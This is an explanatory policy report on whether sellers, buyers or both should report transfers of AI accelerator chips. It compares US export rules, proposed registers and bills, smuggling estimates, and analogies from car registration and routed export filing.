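# Who should report a transfer of AI accelerators: the seller, the buyer or both?

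## What is an AI accelerator transfer, and who could be made to report it?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip designed for training and running AI models, or a card or server built around such chips. A transfer is a change in who owns an accelerator. The transferor, usually a seller, gives it up, and the transferee, usually a buyer, receives it. A government that wants to know who holds these chips can require either party, or both, to file a transfer report, which lists the items transferred, the parties and the date. The government can use these reports to build a register, a database of accelerators and their last reported owners.

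### Why governments want the reports

Interest in these transfers comes mostly from export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the rules. Its main worry is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to forbidden buyers or countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists BIS's sources of information: trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures, and checks on overseas sites.

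These methods catch smugglers, but they leave large gaps. Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that neither BIS nor the chip companies have a clear picture of how much smuggling there is, where it happens or who does it. They counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They think a database of reported owners and locations would make diversion easier to spot and help BIS decide where to send the few people it has.

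In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about chips that may have reached China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the main purpose of that week's hearings was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and that Huang did not give a number. Huang also said he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. McGuire wants investigators to go to Nvidia and all of its customers and establish how many chips went to which data centres. They would be reconstructing, years late, roughly what a register would have recorded at the time.

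### How many chips go astray

Nobody has an actual count of smuggled chips. The available figures come from models, which use different units. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They simulated two routes. In one, small sellers buy through shell companies. In the other, cloud providers in South and Southeast Asia buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China. For the small sellers, they multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150) by the monthly volume per vendor (17 to 1,000 chips). The volume per vendor alone varies by a factor of almost sixty, which helps explain why the final range is so wide.

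*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a longer period and gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. An H100-equivalent measures computing capacity, not devices, and a total in this unit is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic per second. In Epoch AI's tally of alleged cases, 400 of the older A100 chips come to 126 H100-equivalents, while about 80,000 chips in another case, half of them newer B200s, come to about 141,000. The same model also gives a device count of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, with an interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. The two totals describe the same goods, so they should not be added together. The chip count is the relevant one for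 judging how much a register might miss, because a register lists devices.

In October 2026 Tavenner cited an estimate that "over 450,000" advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but did not name its source. It could be Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips. It could also be an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk, which Epoch AI quotes for comparison, although his figure of 452,000 is in H100-equivalents rather than chips.

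These figures support each other less than they seem to. Zakaria started from the CNAS number for 2024, and Epoch AI took many of the vendor assumptions in one half of its model from the same source. The other half starts from public allegations, which total about 157,000 chips, and scales them up using a guess at the share of smuggling that becomes public (a median of 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80). Newer reporting may raise the totals. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays an account in The Information of a single intermediary who helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China.

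Researchers can document only a tiny amount by comparison when they trace individual items. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

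Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records of server shipments from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap does not prove smuggling, but it can be seen only because both countries recorded the trade.

### From designer to second-hand buyer

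Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, so its sales chain matters most. It designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad. According to Grunewald and Fist, it typically sells them to partner companies that assemble them into servers, often with eight accelerators in each. These companies sell the servers to AI laboratories and cloud providers, either directly or through several layers of distributors and resellers. On large orders, the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate together, so Nvidia may know who is buying a server that it does not itself sell. It knows much less about the smaller sales further down the chain, where Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling begins.

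Here is an invented history for one accelerator, with every kind of event in it:

| Event | New owner? | New address? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sells the chip to a server maker and ships it | Yes | Yes |
| The server maker sells the finished server to a distributor and ships it | Yes | Yes |
| The distributor sells it to a reseller, and it stays in the same warehouse | Yes | No |
| The reseller sells it to a data-centre operator and ships it | Yes | Yes |
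| The operator moves it to another of its own buildings | No | Yes |
| The operator leases it to a customer without moving it | No | No |
| The operator sells it to a second-hand buyer and ships it | Yes | Yes |

The number of reports this history produces depends on what counts as a reportable event. Grunewald and Fist drafted text for a US regulation under which the owner before the transfer would report any change of ownership or location. An ownership change is any transfer of ownership from one entity to another, including gifts and transfers between affiliated companies, even if the item never moves. Loans and leases do not count. A merger or acquisition may count if it gives a new entity control of the item, so one takeover could require a report covering every accelerator the acquired company has. A location change is any move from one physical address to another, including between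 two buildings of the same company. Temporary moves for a demonstration or test also count, unless BIS exempts them.

The following counts ignore the draft's size threshold and its limit to changes with some foreign element. If only a change of owner counts, the history above yields five reports when one party files and ten when both do. If a change of either owner or site counts, as in the draft, there are six reports when one party files, because the operator's move between its own buildings is included. A sale and its delivery can share a report, since the draft's form asks for both the new owner and the new site. Requiring both parties to file gives eleven reports rather than twelve, because the operator is the only party to its own move.

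The location definition is also broader than it looks. Read literally, it counts two movements when a server stops at a freight forwarder's warehouse on its way to the buyer. The draft would also cover many loans, because lending a server to someone at another address involves moving it, even though its ownership doesn't change. Neither definition covers a lease in which the server stays where it is.

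That exception covers a good deal of business. Grunewald describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. The rentals changed neither the servers' owner nor their location. A lease can also follow a chain of sales. According to Chinese financing filings, the AI developer Moonshot rents Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, even an accurate register of owners would list the drone distributor and not Moonshot.

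### What "transfer" means in US export law

US export rules mostly track shipments and users rather than ownership. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export of goods as a shipment out of the United States, and BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. Under the export and reexport definitions, a change of ownership alone can count for certain spacecraft, which can be sold without being shipped, but there is no such general provision for chips.

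A Malaysian distributor that sells a server to a Malaysian reseller has neither exported nor reexported it, and has made an in-country transfer only if the end use or end user changed. A data centre, meanwhile, can make a transfer in the legal sense by taking on a new customer, without selling or moving any hardware. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for overseas data centres that begin supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control covers a change of use after the original export, even if the company holding the chips took no part in that export. Because the legal definition can exclude a sale and include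 a change of customer, a rule meant to keep track of owners needs its own definition of a transfer.

### Four ways to place the duty

Every change of owner has two parties who could report it, the transferor and the transferee. A single-party duty falls on only one of them. A dual-party duty requires both to report the same transfer independently. A file-and-confirm duty requires one party to file a report and the other to accept, correct or reject it.

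| Design | Who files | What the party knows first-hand | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferor only | The party giving up the accelerator | What it handed over, when, and whom it billed | Who is really behind the buyer, and where the item will end up |
| Transferee only | The party receiving it | What arrived, where it put it, and who controls its own company | Where the item came from before this seller had it |
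| Both | Each party, separately | Its own side of the deal, as above | The other party's side, as above |
| File-and-confirm | One party; the other responds | The filer knows its own side; the responder can check the filing against its own records | The filer relies on the other party's details; the responder relies on the filer for anything it cannot check |

The column on trust matters because a report usually contains both kinds of information. The CNAS draft, for example, would have the seller give the name and address of whoever owns or operates the site where the accelerator is going, which the seller learns from the buyer. If the buyer is a shell company with a rented address, an honest seller will report the rented address. A buyer filing for itself can read the serial numbers on the servers it receives, but knows only what the reseller told it about their history. Neither learns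 from its own deal what happens two sales later, which is the limit Huang was referring to when he spoke of his customers' customers.

Companies in the middle of the chain are transferees in one deal and transferors in the next, so a distributor that buys and resells has to file whether the rule covers only transferors or only transferees. The choice between the two rules affects only whether the first and last owners file. In the invented history, the accelerator passes through six owners in five transfers. The designer files only if transferors must report, and the second-hand buyer, who has the machine now, files only if transferees must.

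## Whom do present rules and proposals require to report?

The newest US duty to report chip transfers falls on the supplier and took effect on 19 November 2026. It is part of the BIS interim final rule on remote access, which applies while the agency takes comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

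Companies headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent, can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if, in the words of BIS, "certain reporting requirements are met". Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor (the party making an in-country transfer) files the reports.

### A report in place of a licence

When a server maker ships to a data centre in Malaysia, it reports the shipment if the data centre belongs to a US cloud company, but has to apply for a licence first if the data centre belongs to a Malaysian company. In both cases the supplier informs BIS, and it also has to find out where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The customer knows this first-hand, while the supplier largely takes it on trust. If a shell company passed itself off as the subsidiary of a US firm, officials would only receive a report of a sale that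 they would otherwise have reviewed in advance.

According to Morrison Foerster's description, the US cloud company would file nothing when the servers arrived. If it later sold them to a Malaysian firm, it would become the transferor and would need a licence, because the new buyer doesn't qualify for the exemption.

The report is required only where the five-country licence requirement applies, so it covers only part of the trade. The same rule formally removes the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, but keeps or restores licensing for several groups of countries, including the group that contains China. A sale to an ordinary customer elsewhere generally needs neither a licence nor this report. The same is true of a sale inside the United States, because it is not an export. A sale between two Malaysian middlemen may also need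 neither, unless the end use or end user changes.

The rule does place one duty directly on whoever holds the chips. Under the licence requirement mentioned above, overseas data centres need a licence to supply computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. The data centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must apply for it. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. Data centres that supplied this much before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

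A data centre that serves none of those companies has no reason to apply, no matter how many chips it has bought or from whom. Suppliers need a licence under this control only if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that does serve one of them. Grunewald and Fist criticise export law's reliance on knowledge more generally. They argue that companies have an incentive to do only minimal checks, because criminal penalties require a wilful violation and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge. The November rule is meant to counter this by requiring chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Under a plain transfer-reporting rule, by contrast, the seller would have to report every covered sale, suspicious or not, and could not escape that duty by failing to ask questions.

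### Older duties on chip makers and exporters

BIS had made permission conditional on a notice before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a 2023 rule that created a licence exception, "notified advanced computing", which required a notification for exports of certain chips that performed just below the restricted level.

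Another duty concerns "front-end fabricators", the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out a BIS rule that gives them clearer tests for vetting new customers and improves reporting on transactions with newer customers who may pose a higher risk of diversion. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports connected with "authorised" chip designers. After 13 April 2026, a designer loses this temporary status 180 days after applying to become an "approved" one.

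These reports cover the factory's supply of chips to the company that ordered them, which comes before the chain of sales in the invented history. A forbidden company can get chips at this step by ordering them through someone else, without smuggling a finished server. Grunewald and Fist note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC came under investigation for its part in making chips for Huawei. A register that began with the designer's first sale would miss chips obtained this way.

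### The 2023 proposal for a register

None of these duties produces a running record of owners. The same two researchers proposed one in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). BIS would build a register of exported chips by attaching a reporting requirement to licences it would normally approve. It already did something similar for certain high-performance computers. After export, further reports would be due whenever a chip was resold, destroyed or lost.

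The proposal does not name the party that would file these later reports. This matters a great deal for resales, but hardly at all for lost or destroyed chips, which have only one owner. The original exporter holds the licence but may never hear of a resale. The reseller and its buyer both know about it, but the paper does not specify whether one or both should tell BIS.

Two other parts of the plan give the seller a reason to report a sale. BIS would inspect chips picked at random from the register, and the listed owner would have to produce them at short notice. If nobody had reported a sale, the seller would have to explain why it no longer had the chip. The paper also suggests that for large exports, BIS could make exporters contractually require their customers to get a licence before reselling. BIS would then learn of the planned resale from the seller's application.

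### The 2025 draft, clause by clause

Two years later, Grunewald and Fist proposed a leaner version, which they think BIS could adopt under its existing powers and without a larger budget. Their draft, discussed above in connection with the meaning of "transfer", would add a § 743.7 to the export regulations. They modelled it on an existing reporting duty for thermal imaging cameras.

The duty would apply to changes of ownership or location that involve a foreign place or company and "more than 100 items controlled by ECCN 4A090" in any three-month period. An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is the code under which the regulations list a type of goods. Entry 4A090 covers computers and related products, while the chips are listed under 3A090, which the draft does not mention. Because the draft uses the entry for computers, the limit depends on what counts as an "item". If a server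 with eight accelerators is one item, a company could transfer 100 servers, containing 800 accelerators, in three months without filing. If each accelerator card is an item, it could transfer only 100 cards without filing.

The draft also does not make clear whether to add together all of an owner's transfers in three months or only those to the same buyer. If only transfers to the same buyer are added together, a smuggler could avoid being reported by splitting its orders among several companies.

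Even on the stricter reading, much of the trade that worries the two authors could fall below the threshold. They estimate from news reports that vendors in China each sell about 200 controlled chips a year on average, or 50 a quarter. A foreign reseller that supplied only one such vendor would never have to file. Their model also allows for vendors that sell up to 1,000 chips a month, and a reseller supplying one of those would pass the threshold quickly if each chip counted as an item. The draft is therefore better suited to large diversions than to the small shell-company purchases in one of the paper's two smuggling routes.

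Under the draft regulation, "the owner prior to the transfer" must ensure that the report reaches BIS. The owner could presumably have an agent file it but would remain responsible. The paper's main text instead assigns the report to "anyone who initiates a transaction". In many sales that would be the buyer, who places the order. In others it would be the seller, who made the offer, and in a negotiated deal each side could plausibly claim that the other started it. The regulation's wording is much better, since ownership before the sale is a matter of record. The main text may just be a loose paraphrase, but a legislator who relied on it would end up with a different rule.

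**What the report contains.** The filer would send a purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet with a line for each item:

- its serial number, or more exactly the most tamper-resistant identifier that someone can inspect on the device
- the product name, the ECCN and whether anyone has declared the item lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the new site
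- the expected start and completion dates of the transaction

The spreadsheet has no field for the old owner. BIS would have to get that from the purchase order or the email the spreadsheet is attached to, which is awkward for a database meant to show a chain of owners. The spreadsheet does have a field for lost items, but no clause makes a loss reportable in itself, whereas the 2023 proposal did. An owner whose chips went missing, and who never sold or moved anything else, might never have to report the loss.

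The report is due by the last day of the month after the month of the transfer. A sale on 1 July would have to be reported by 31 August, 61 days later, and a sale on 31 January by the end of February. The main text again gives a simpler version, "within a month". Grunewald and Fist themselves say that smuggled chips in 2024 took weeks rather than months to reach Chinese buyers, so a report that met the deadline could easily arrive after the chips had. It would help investigators trace the chips afterwards, but BIS could seldom count on it to stop a shipment.

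A few details of the text would need fixing before BIS could adopt it. Some clauses refer only to "exports", which would leave out sales within a foreign country, even though the duty is supposed to cover them.

The two authors expect the costs to be small. Large sellers probably keep this information already and could automate the filing, and small distributors could file by hand because they sell so little. The authors also expect distributors abroad to comply, because failing to report would break US export law and bring heavy penalties, and BIS could blacklist offenders and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them. Those threats should work on a distributor that wants to stay in business, but they are weaker against a company set up to make a few purchases and then be abandoned.

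### One batch of servers under both rules

To compare the draft with the rule in force, suppose a US manufacturer sells 125 servers containing 1,000 accelerators to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells all the servers to a reseller but leaves them in the same warehouse. Within the same three months, the reseller sells 65 servers to one local data centre and 60 to another, and delivers them. No US company owns any of the Singaporean firms.

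Under the CNAS draft, the manufacturer reports the first sale and the distributor reports the second. The reseller has transferred 125 servers, but neither customer has received more than 100, so whether the reseller must report depends on whether its transfers to the two customers count together. If it doesn't have to report, the register still lists it as the owner of servers that are now in two data centres.

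The November 2026 rule treats the same events differently. The manufacturer needs a licence for the export. The sale in the warehouse may require nothing if it changes neither the end use nor the end user. The deliveries require a further licence if the servers go to an end user that the first licence didn't cover. If one of the data centres belonged to a US company, the supplier could use the exemption for that delivery and report it instead.

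In both versions of the scenario, the data centres receive 1,000 accelerators and do not report them to BIS. A government using the draft would have to rely on the reseller's report of where the servers went, and would have no report if the threshold exempted the reseller.

### Reports about customers and buildings

Senator Mitt Romney raised an idea similar to the CNAS notification at a hearing in April 2024. That December, he and four other senators introduced a bill with a different approach. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and placed duties on both chip sellers and data centre owners. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

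Sellers of controlled chips and computers would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. At a minimum, they would have collected the customer's name, its internet address where relevant, the place of use, and its beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns or controls it), which is the item most likely to expose a shell company. Most of this information would have stayed in the sellers' files. Sellers would have reported regularly on their "implementation and adherence", meaning whether they were carrying out the checks. They would also have had to identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security, so the government would have learned of a particular sale if the seller found it suspicious.

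The bill would have required owners of very large data centres to report each site's location and the owner's name, but not the number of chips, their serial numbers or their suppliers. A site would have counted if its machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. Most data centres that could hide a few thousand smuggled chips would have been far too small to count.

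Both the sellers and some of the eventual holders would have reported, but nobody could have matched their reports, because a seller's statement that it checks its customers cannot confirm or contradict a data-centre owner's statement that it has a building in a certain place. The bill required "any person who owns a covered data center" to report it, so a company that bought one would have had to report, but the previous owner would not have had to report giving it up.

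S. 5616's customer checks applied to cloud companies as well as chip sellers, so they also covered server rentals, which an ownership register misses. A firm like Megaspeed, which rented out servers without selling or moving them, would have had to identify its foreign customers if the law applied to it.

### Reports when a chip goes missing

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House and Senate in May 2025, would rely on information from the chips themselves. According to Grunewald and Fist, the bill would require restricted AI chips to have location verification within six months. After that, an exporter would have to tell BIS if a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern.

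For such checks, Grunewald and Fist favour measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. A signal's speed is limited, so a quick answer means that the chip is nearby. With enough servers outside China, an owner could show that a chip was not in China without giving the designer access to any other data on the chip.

Under this bill, the exporter would not have to report an ordinary sale. It would report only when something appeared to have gone wrong, possibly years after it had sold the chip and after several further sales. It could tell BIS which chip had stopped responding and who first bought it, but not necessarily who had it now. A lack of response would not prove diversion either, since somebody may have unplugged the machine. A register of transfers would name the last known owner, and BIS could ask that company where the chip was.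 Grunewald and Fist propose combining the two by having BIS ask owners to verify a chip's location and report whether the check succeeded.

They would also have designers ask buyers to verify the location of their chips within a month of shipment. This comes closer to reporting by both parties than anything in their draft regulation. The seller would tell BIS who had bought the chips and where they were going, and the buyer would show the designer that the chips had arrived somewhere permissible. But the buyer's evidence would go to a company, not the government, and would cover only the chips' location. An intermediary could pass the check while the chips sat in its warehouse, then resell them without naming the new buyer.

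### Inviting outsiders to report

Another Senate bill, from April 2025, would pay whistleblowers for information about export violations. It would not require anyone to report, but it could give employees of the seller, the buyer, a freight company or a bank a good reason to do so. Grunewald and Fist point to the US securities regulator's programme, which pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. They want foreigners to be eligible too, because most violations probably happen abroad. They would go further than the bill by letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

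The table lists the main duties by filer. It has separate rows for the seller and the data-centre owner under S. 5616 because their reports would have had different contents.

| Instrument | Filer | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, five-country exemption | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Supplying advanced chips without a licence to a US-headquartered company, or one with a US parent, in one of the five countries | In force since 19 November 2026; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
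| CNAS register (2023) | Not named for later events | Export; then resale, destruction or loss | Proposal |
| CNAS draft § 743.7 (2025) | Owner before the transfer; the paper's main text has whoever "initiates" it | Change of owner or location with a foreign element, for more than 100 items in three months | Proposal with draft text |
| Chip Security Act | Exporter | A chip stops confirming that it is outside the countries of concern | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
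| S. 5616, chip sellers | Seller | Carrying out the required customer checks; suspicious customers or deals | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 5616, data centres | Owner of the data centre | Owning a site above the computing threshold | Lapsed in January 2025 |

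## What does a report from only the seller, or only the buyer, catch and miss?

None of these instruments requires the buyer of an AI chip to report receiving it. Those that make only one side of a sale report it choose the seller, whom the CNAS draft calls the "owner prior to the transfer". There are good reasons for this, but several apply only to the first sale in a chain, and most smuggling probably begins further down the chain.

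### How many companies would file

Each sale produces one report whether the seller or the buyer has to file it, but the number of companies filing can differ greatly. Suppose a manufacturer sells servers to five distributors, each distributor sells to ten resellers, and each reseller sells to twenty customers who keep them. That makes 1,055 sales. If sellers report, 56 companies file: the manufacturer, the five distributors and the fifty resellers. If buyers report, 1,055 companies file once each.

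A government would find the 56 much easier to train and audit, and the manufacturer easiest of all. The manufacturer's five reports also matter more than their number suggests, because it has the serial number of everything it ships and can tell the authority which machines exist. If only buyers file, a server enters the register when its first buyer reports it, and if that buyer never does, the authority has no sign that the server exists. The authority could ask the manufacturer for a list of what it made, but it would then be relying on the seller.

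The advantage shrinks quickly down the chain. In this example the fifty resellers write 1,000 of the 1,055 reports, and resellers are the companies Nvidia and BIS know least about. If some of the resellers' customers sell the machines again, those customers become filers too, and they are probably smaller than the resellers.

A large cloud company could report its purchases as easily as Nvidia reports its sales. It is harder to get reports from customers who buy a few servers, perhaps only once, and may never have heard of the rule.

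### What each side knows

The seller knows which machines it shipped, but has to take the customer's word for who the customer is. Grunewald and Fist retell a case from the technology news site The Information in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, from a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. It also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips for a while, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips left for China.

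If only sellers had to report, an honest supplier would have reported a sale to a Malaysian company and a delivery to a Malaysian data centre. If only buyers had to report, the shell company could have reported the same things. Either report would have been accurate at the time, and neither would have mentioned China. The shell company knew who was behind it and where the chips would go next, and the government could have asked for both on a form. But a company set up to deceive its supplier would presumably have deceived the government too.

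The buyer's better knowledge is most useful when the buyer is honest. A genuine data-centre operator knows which building holds each server, while its supplier may know only a delivery address, which could belong to a freight forwarder. Buyers' reports would therefore give inspectors a good guide to where honest companies keep their servers, but inspectors have the least reason to visit those companies.

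### What the filer gets out of it

A duty to report sales would not by itself remove the seller's incentive to do only minimal checks on customers, since a seller could copy down whatever name and address the buyer gave. But sellers would have a reason to file if doing so ended their responsibility for the item.

California does this with cars. Within five calendar days of the sale, the seller must notify the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) of the sale date, the names and addresses of both parties and a description of the vehicle, according to *Vehicle Code section 5900*, as reproduced by Public.Law. The buyer separately has ten days after the sale to transfer ownership to its name, according to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*.

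The seller has a selfish reason to file. California DMV's *Notice of Transfer and Release of Liability* says that once the department has the notice, the buyer becomes responsible for parking tickets, traffic violations and civil lawsuits arising after the sale date. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 5602*, the sale must be genuine and the seller must have handed over the vehicle. The seller must also have signed over the certificate of ownership, sent the department the notice, or sent it the papers and fees for the buyer's registration.

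The seller's notice does not make the buyer the owner in the state's records. On an older version of its web page, the California DMV told sellers that the record would not be permanently transferred out of their name until the new owner had applied and paid the fees. If only the seller files, the car stays in the seller's name, with a note that somebody else has it. The buyer's application carries more weight, partly because it comes with the title signed by the seller, which gives the department some evidence from both parties in one filing.

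California has good reason not to treat a seller's report as proof of who owns a car. If it did, a seller could make a stranger the owner of a wrecked car by writing the stranger's name on a form. A chip register that relied only on sellers' reports would have the same weakness. A reseller that had sent 500 accelerators to China could report selling them to a real university in Malaysia, and the university would not be asked to confirm the sale.

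A one-sided report can also fail because it is incomplete. For example, if a seller leaves the sale date off the notice, California DMV staff cannot use it to update the vehicle's record.

A chip rule could likewise release a seller from responsibility for chips it has reported selling. In the random inspections of the 2023 CNAS proposal, the seller could show its report to account for chips it no longer had. This gives an honest company a decent incentive to report, especially if it handles thousands of servers.

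The release could not also cover blame for the sale itself, though, because a distributor that suspected its customer could then sell anyway and avoid blame by filing a form. Under current export law, BIS's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* provides that delegating a task to an agent or anyone else does not in itself relieve a company of responsibility for complying.

Car buyers have an incentive to register that would be harder to recreate for buyers of AI accelerators. Drivers want the registration because driving without one is illegal and the number plate is in plain sight. Each parking ticket also tests whether the state's records are correct. A server runs just as well unregistered, and it can be kept in a locked building, out of public view.

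The designer could give owners a reason to register their chips by refusing warranty repairs, technical support or further sales to those who don't. Nvidia has the market power to try this. Grunewald and Fist suggest that it could refuse to sell to partners that do not take extra measures against smuggling, and it could make the same threat to those partners' customers. The threat should persuade a data centre that runs thousands of accelerators, expects some to fail and wants to buy the next model. It would have much less effect on a smuggler's shell company that never meant to place a second order, or on a buyer in China that presumably never expected official support.

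### Filers abroad, and filers that vanish

When a US manufacturer sells a server to a foreign distributor, and two more foreign companies then buy it in turn, there are three sales to report. One of the three reports comes from a US company if only sellers must report, and none does if only buyers must. This matters because, according to Grunewald and Fist, BIS can effectively stop or penalise violators that have a presence in the United States but finds it harder to do so elsewhere.

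The last sale in a smuggling chain is another reason to prefer reports from the seller. When a Malaysian company sells banned chips to a Chinese one, a seller-only rule requires the Malaysian company to report, while a buyer-only rule requires the Chinese company to. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit BIS's investigations inside China. In Southeast Asia, BIS can at least hope for help from local authorities. In January 2025, Singapore arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also threatens consequences, such as import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips, for countries that tolerate evasion.

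None of this helps much once the filer no longer exists. Grunewald and Fist estimate that setting up a shell company online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while uncovering what it did can take years. The setup cost is trivial compared with an order worth $120 million.

If only the buyer must report, a shell company can easily file one accurate report and disappear, leaving a register entry for chips that are no longer there. It can just as easily file nothing, and the authority never learns its name. If the seller must report instead, the seller's report names the shell company. The seller also stays in business and can show investigators the order, the payment and the delivery address.

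A seller-only duty can also fail when an honest seller goes out of business. If a distributor goes bankrupt and someone sells off its stock in a hurry, the reports depend on a company that is closing down and on whoever is winding it up. If buyers have the duty, the new owners can report what they bought, so the distributor's collapse need not leave a gap in the register.

### Exports where the buyer takes over the filing

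In US export filing, the reporting duty can move between the seller and the buyer. Before most goods leave the country, someone has to file Electronic Export Information, a record used for trade statistics and export enforcement. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026) generally require it for goods worth more than $2,500, and for goods of any value that need a BIS licence. In a standard export, the US seller files or authorises an agent to do so. In a "routed" export, the foreign buyer authorises an agent in the United States to arrange the shipment and file. The buyer may instead authorise the seller to file, and the export still counts as routed.

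The Census Bureau's *Understanding Routed Export Transactions* (2016) gives the example of a US seller who sells two paintings to a buyer in Italy. The buyer tells the seller to send them to an agent in Florida, who files the export information and ships them to Italy. The seller's own delivery ends in Florida.

The foreign buyer may not file for itself. Whoever files must have an office or residence in the United States and must be in the country when preparing the filing. Someone under US jurisdiction therefore answers for the paperwork even though the buyer controls the export. Both sides also have a strong reason to make sure somebody files, because a carrier may not load the cargo without proof of filing or a valid reason for not having one. A chip register could use the same check when servers leave the United States, but it would miss a server that changes owners in a Singapore warehouse,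 because no carrier is involved.

Requiring a filer whom regulators can reach can put the duty to report on someone who knows little about the goods. When a foreign company's goods have come into the United States and are leaving again unchanged, the rules may treat the customs broker or the warehouse as the US party to the export. Five commenters objected that such parties might not know enough about the goods, including which export controls applied to them. In *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2025), the Census Bureau agreed and clarified that these parties could use information from others in the transaction. But one such party, the operator of a foreign trade zone (a site where companies can hold goods without paying customs duties), cannot decline the role.

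For a routed export, eCFR's *Appendix C to Part 30* divides the filing roughly by which party knows each piece of information. The seller supplies its name, address and identification number, and the classification of the goods. The buyer's agent supplies the date of export, the country of destination and the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the shipment. The agent has to enter the seller's details exactly as the seller gave them. Two commenters wanted the Census Bureau to drop the word "exactly", but it refused because the word is meant to stop agents from reporting something different.

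This arrangement has an advantage that a seller-only report lacks. The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2017) explains that some buyers choose routed exports because they do not want the seller to know who will finally receive the goods, although the government still finds out. A middleman has a commercial motive for this, since a supplier that knows its customers can approach them directly. Chip resellers may well feel the same. If the seller had to report the final destination, an honest reseller would have to name its customers to its supplier or give a vague answer, even though it might be quite willing to name them to BIS.

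### Twelve years of confusion over who files

FreightWaves' *Clarifying 'routed' exports for US data collection, enforcement* reported that the routed system has long confused the people who use it. Part of the trouble is that two agencies use the term differently, as BIS explained in a proposal in the Federal Register (2014). For the Census Bureau, an export was routed if the buyer's agent had authority both to arrange the shipment and to file the export information. For BIS, authority to arrange the shipment was enough. When the buyer's agent was moving the goods but the buyer had not taken on responsibility for any licence, traders did not know whether to mark the export as routed or whether the agent was allowed to file.

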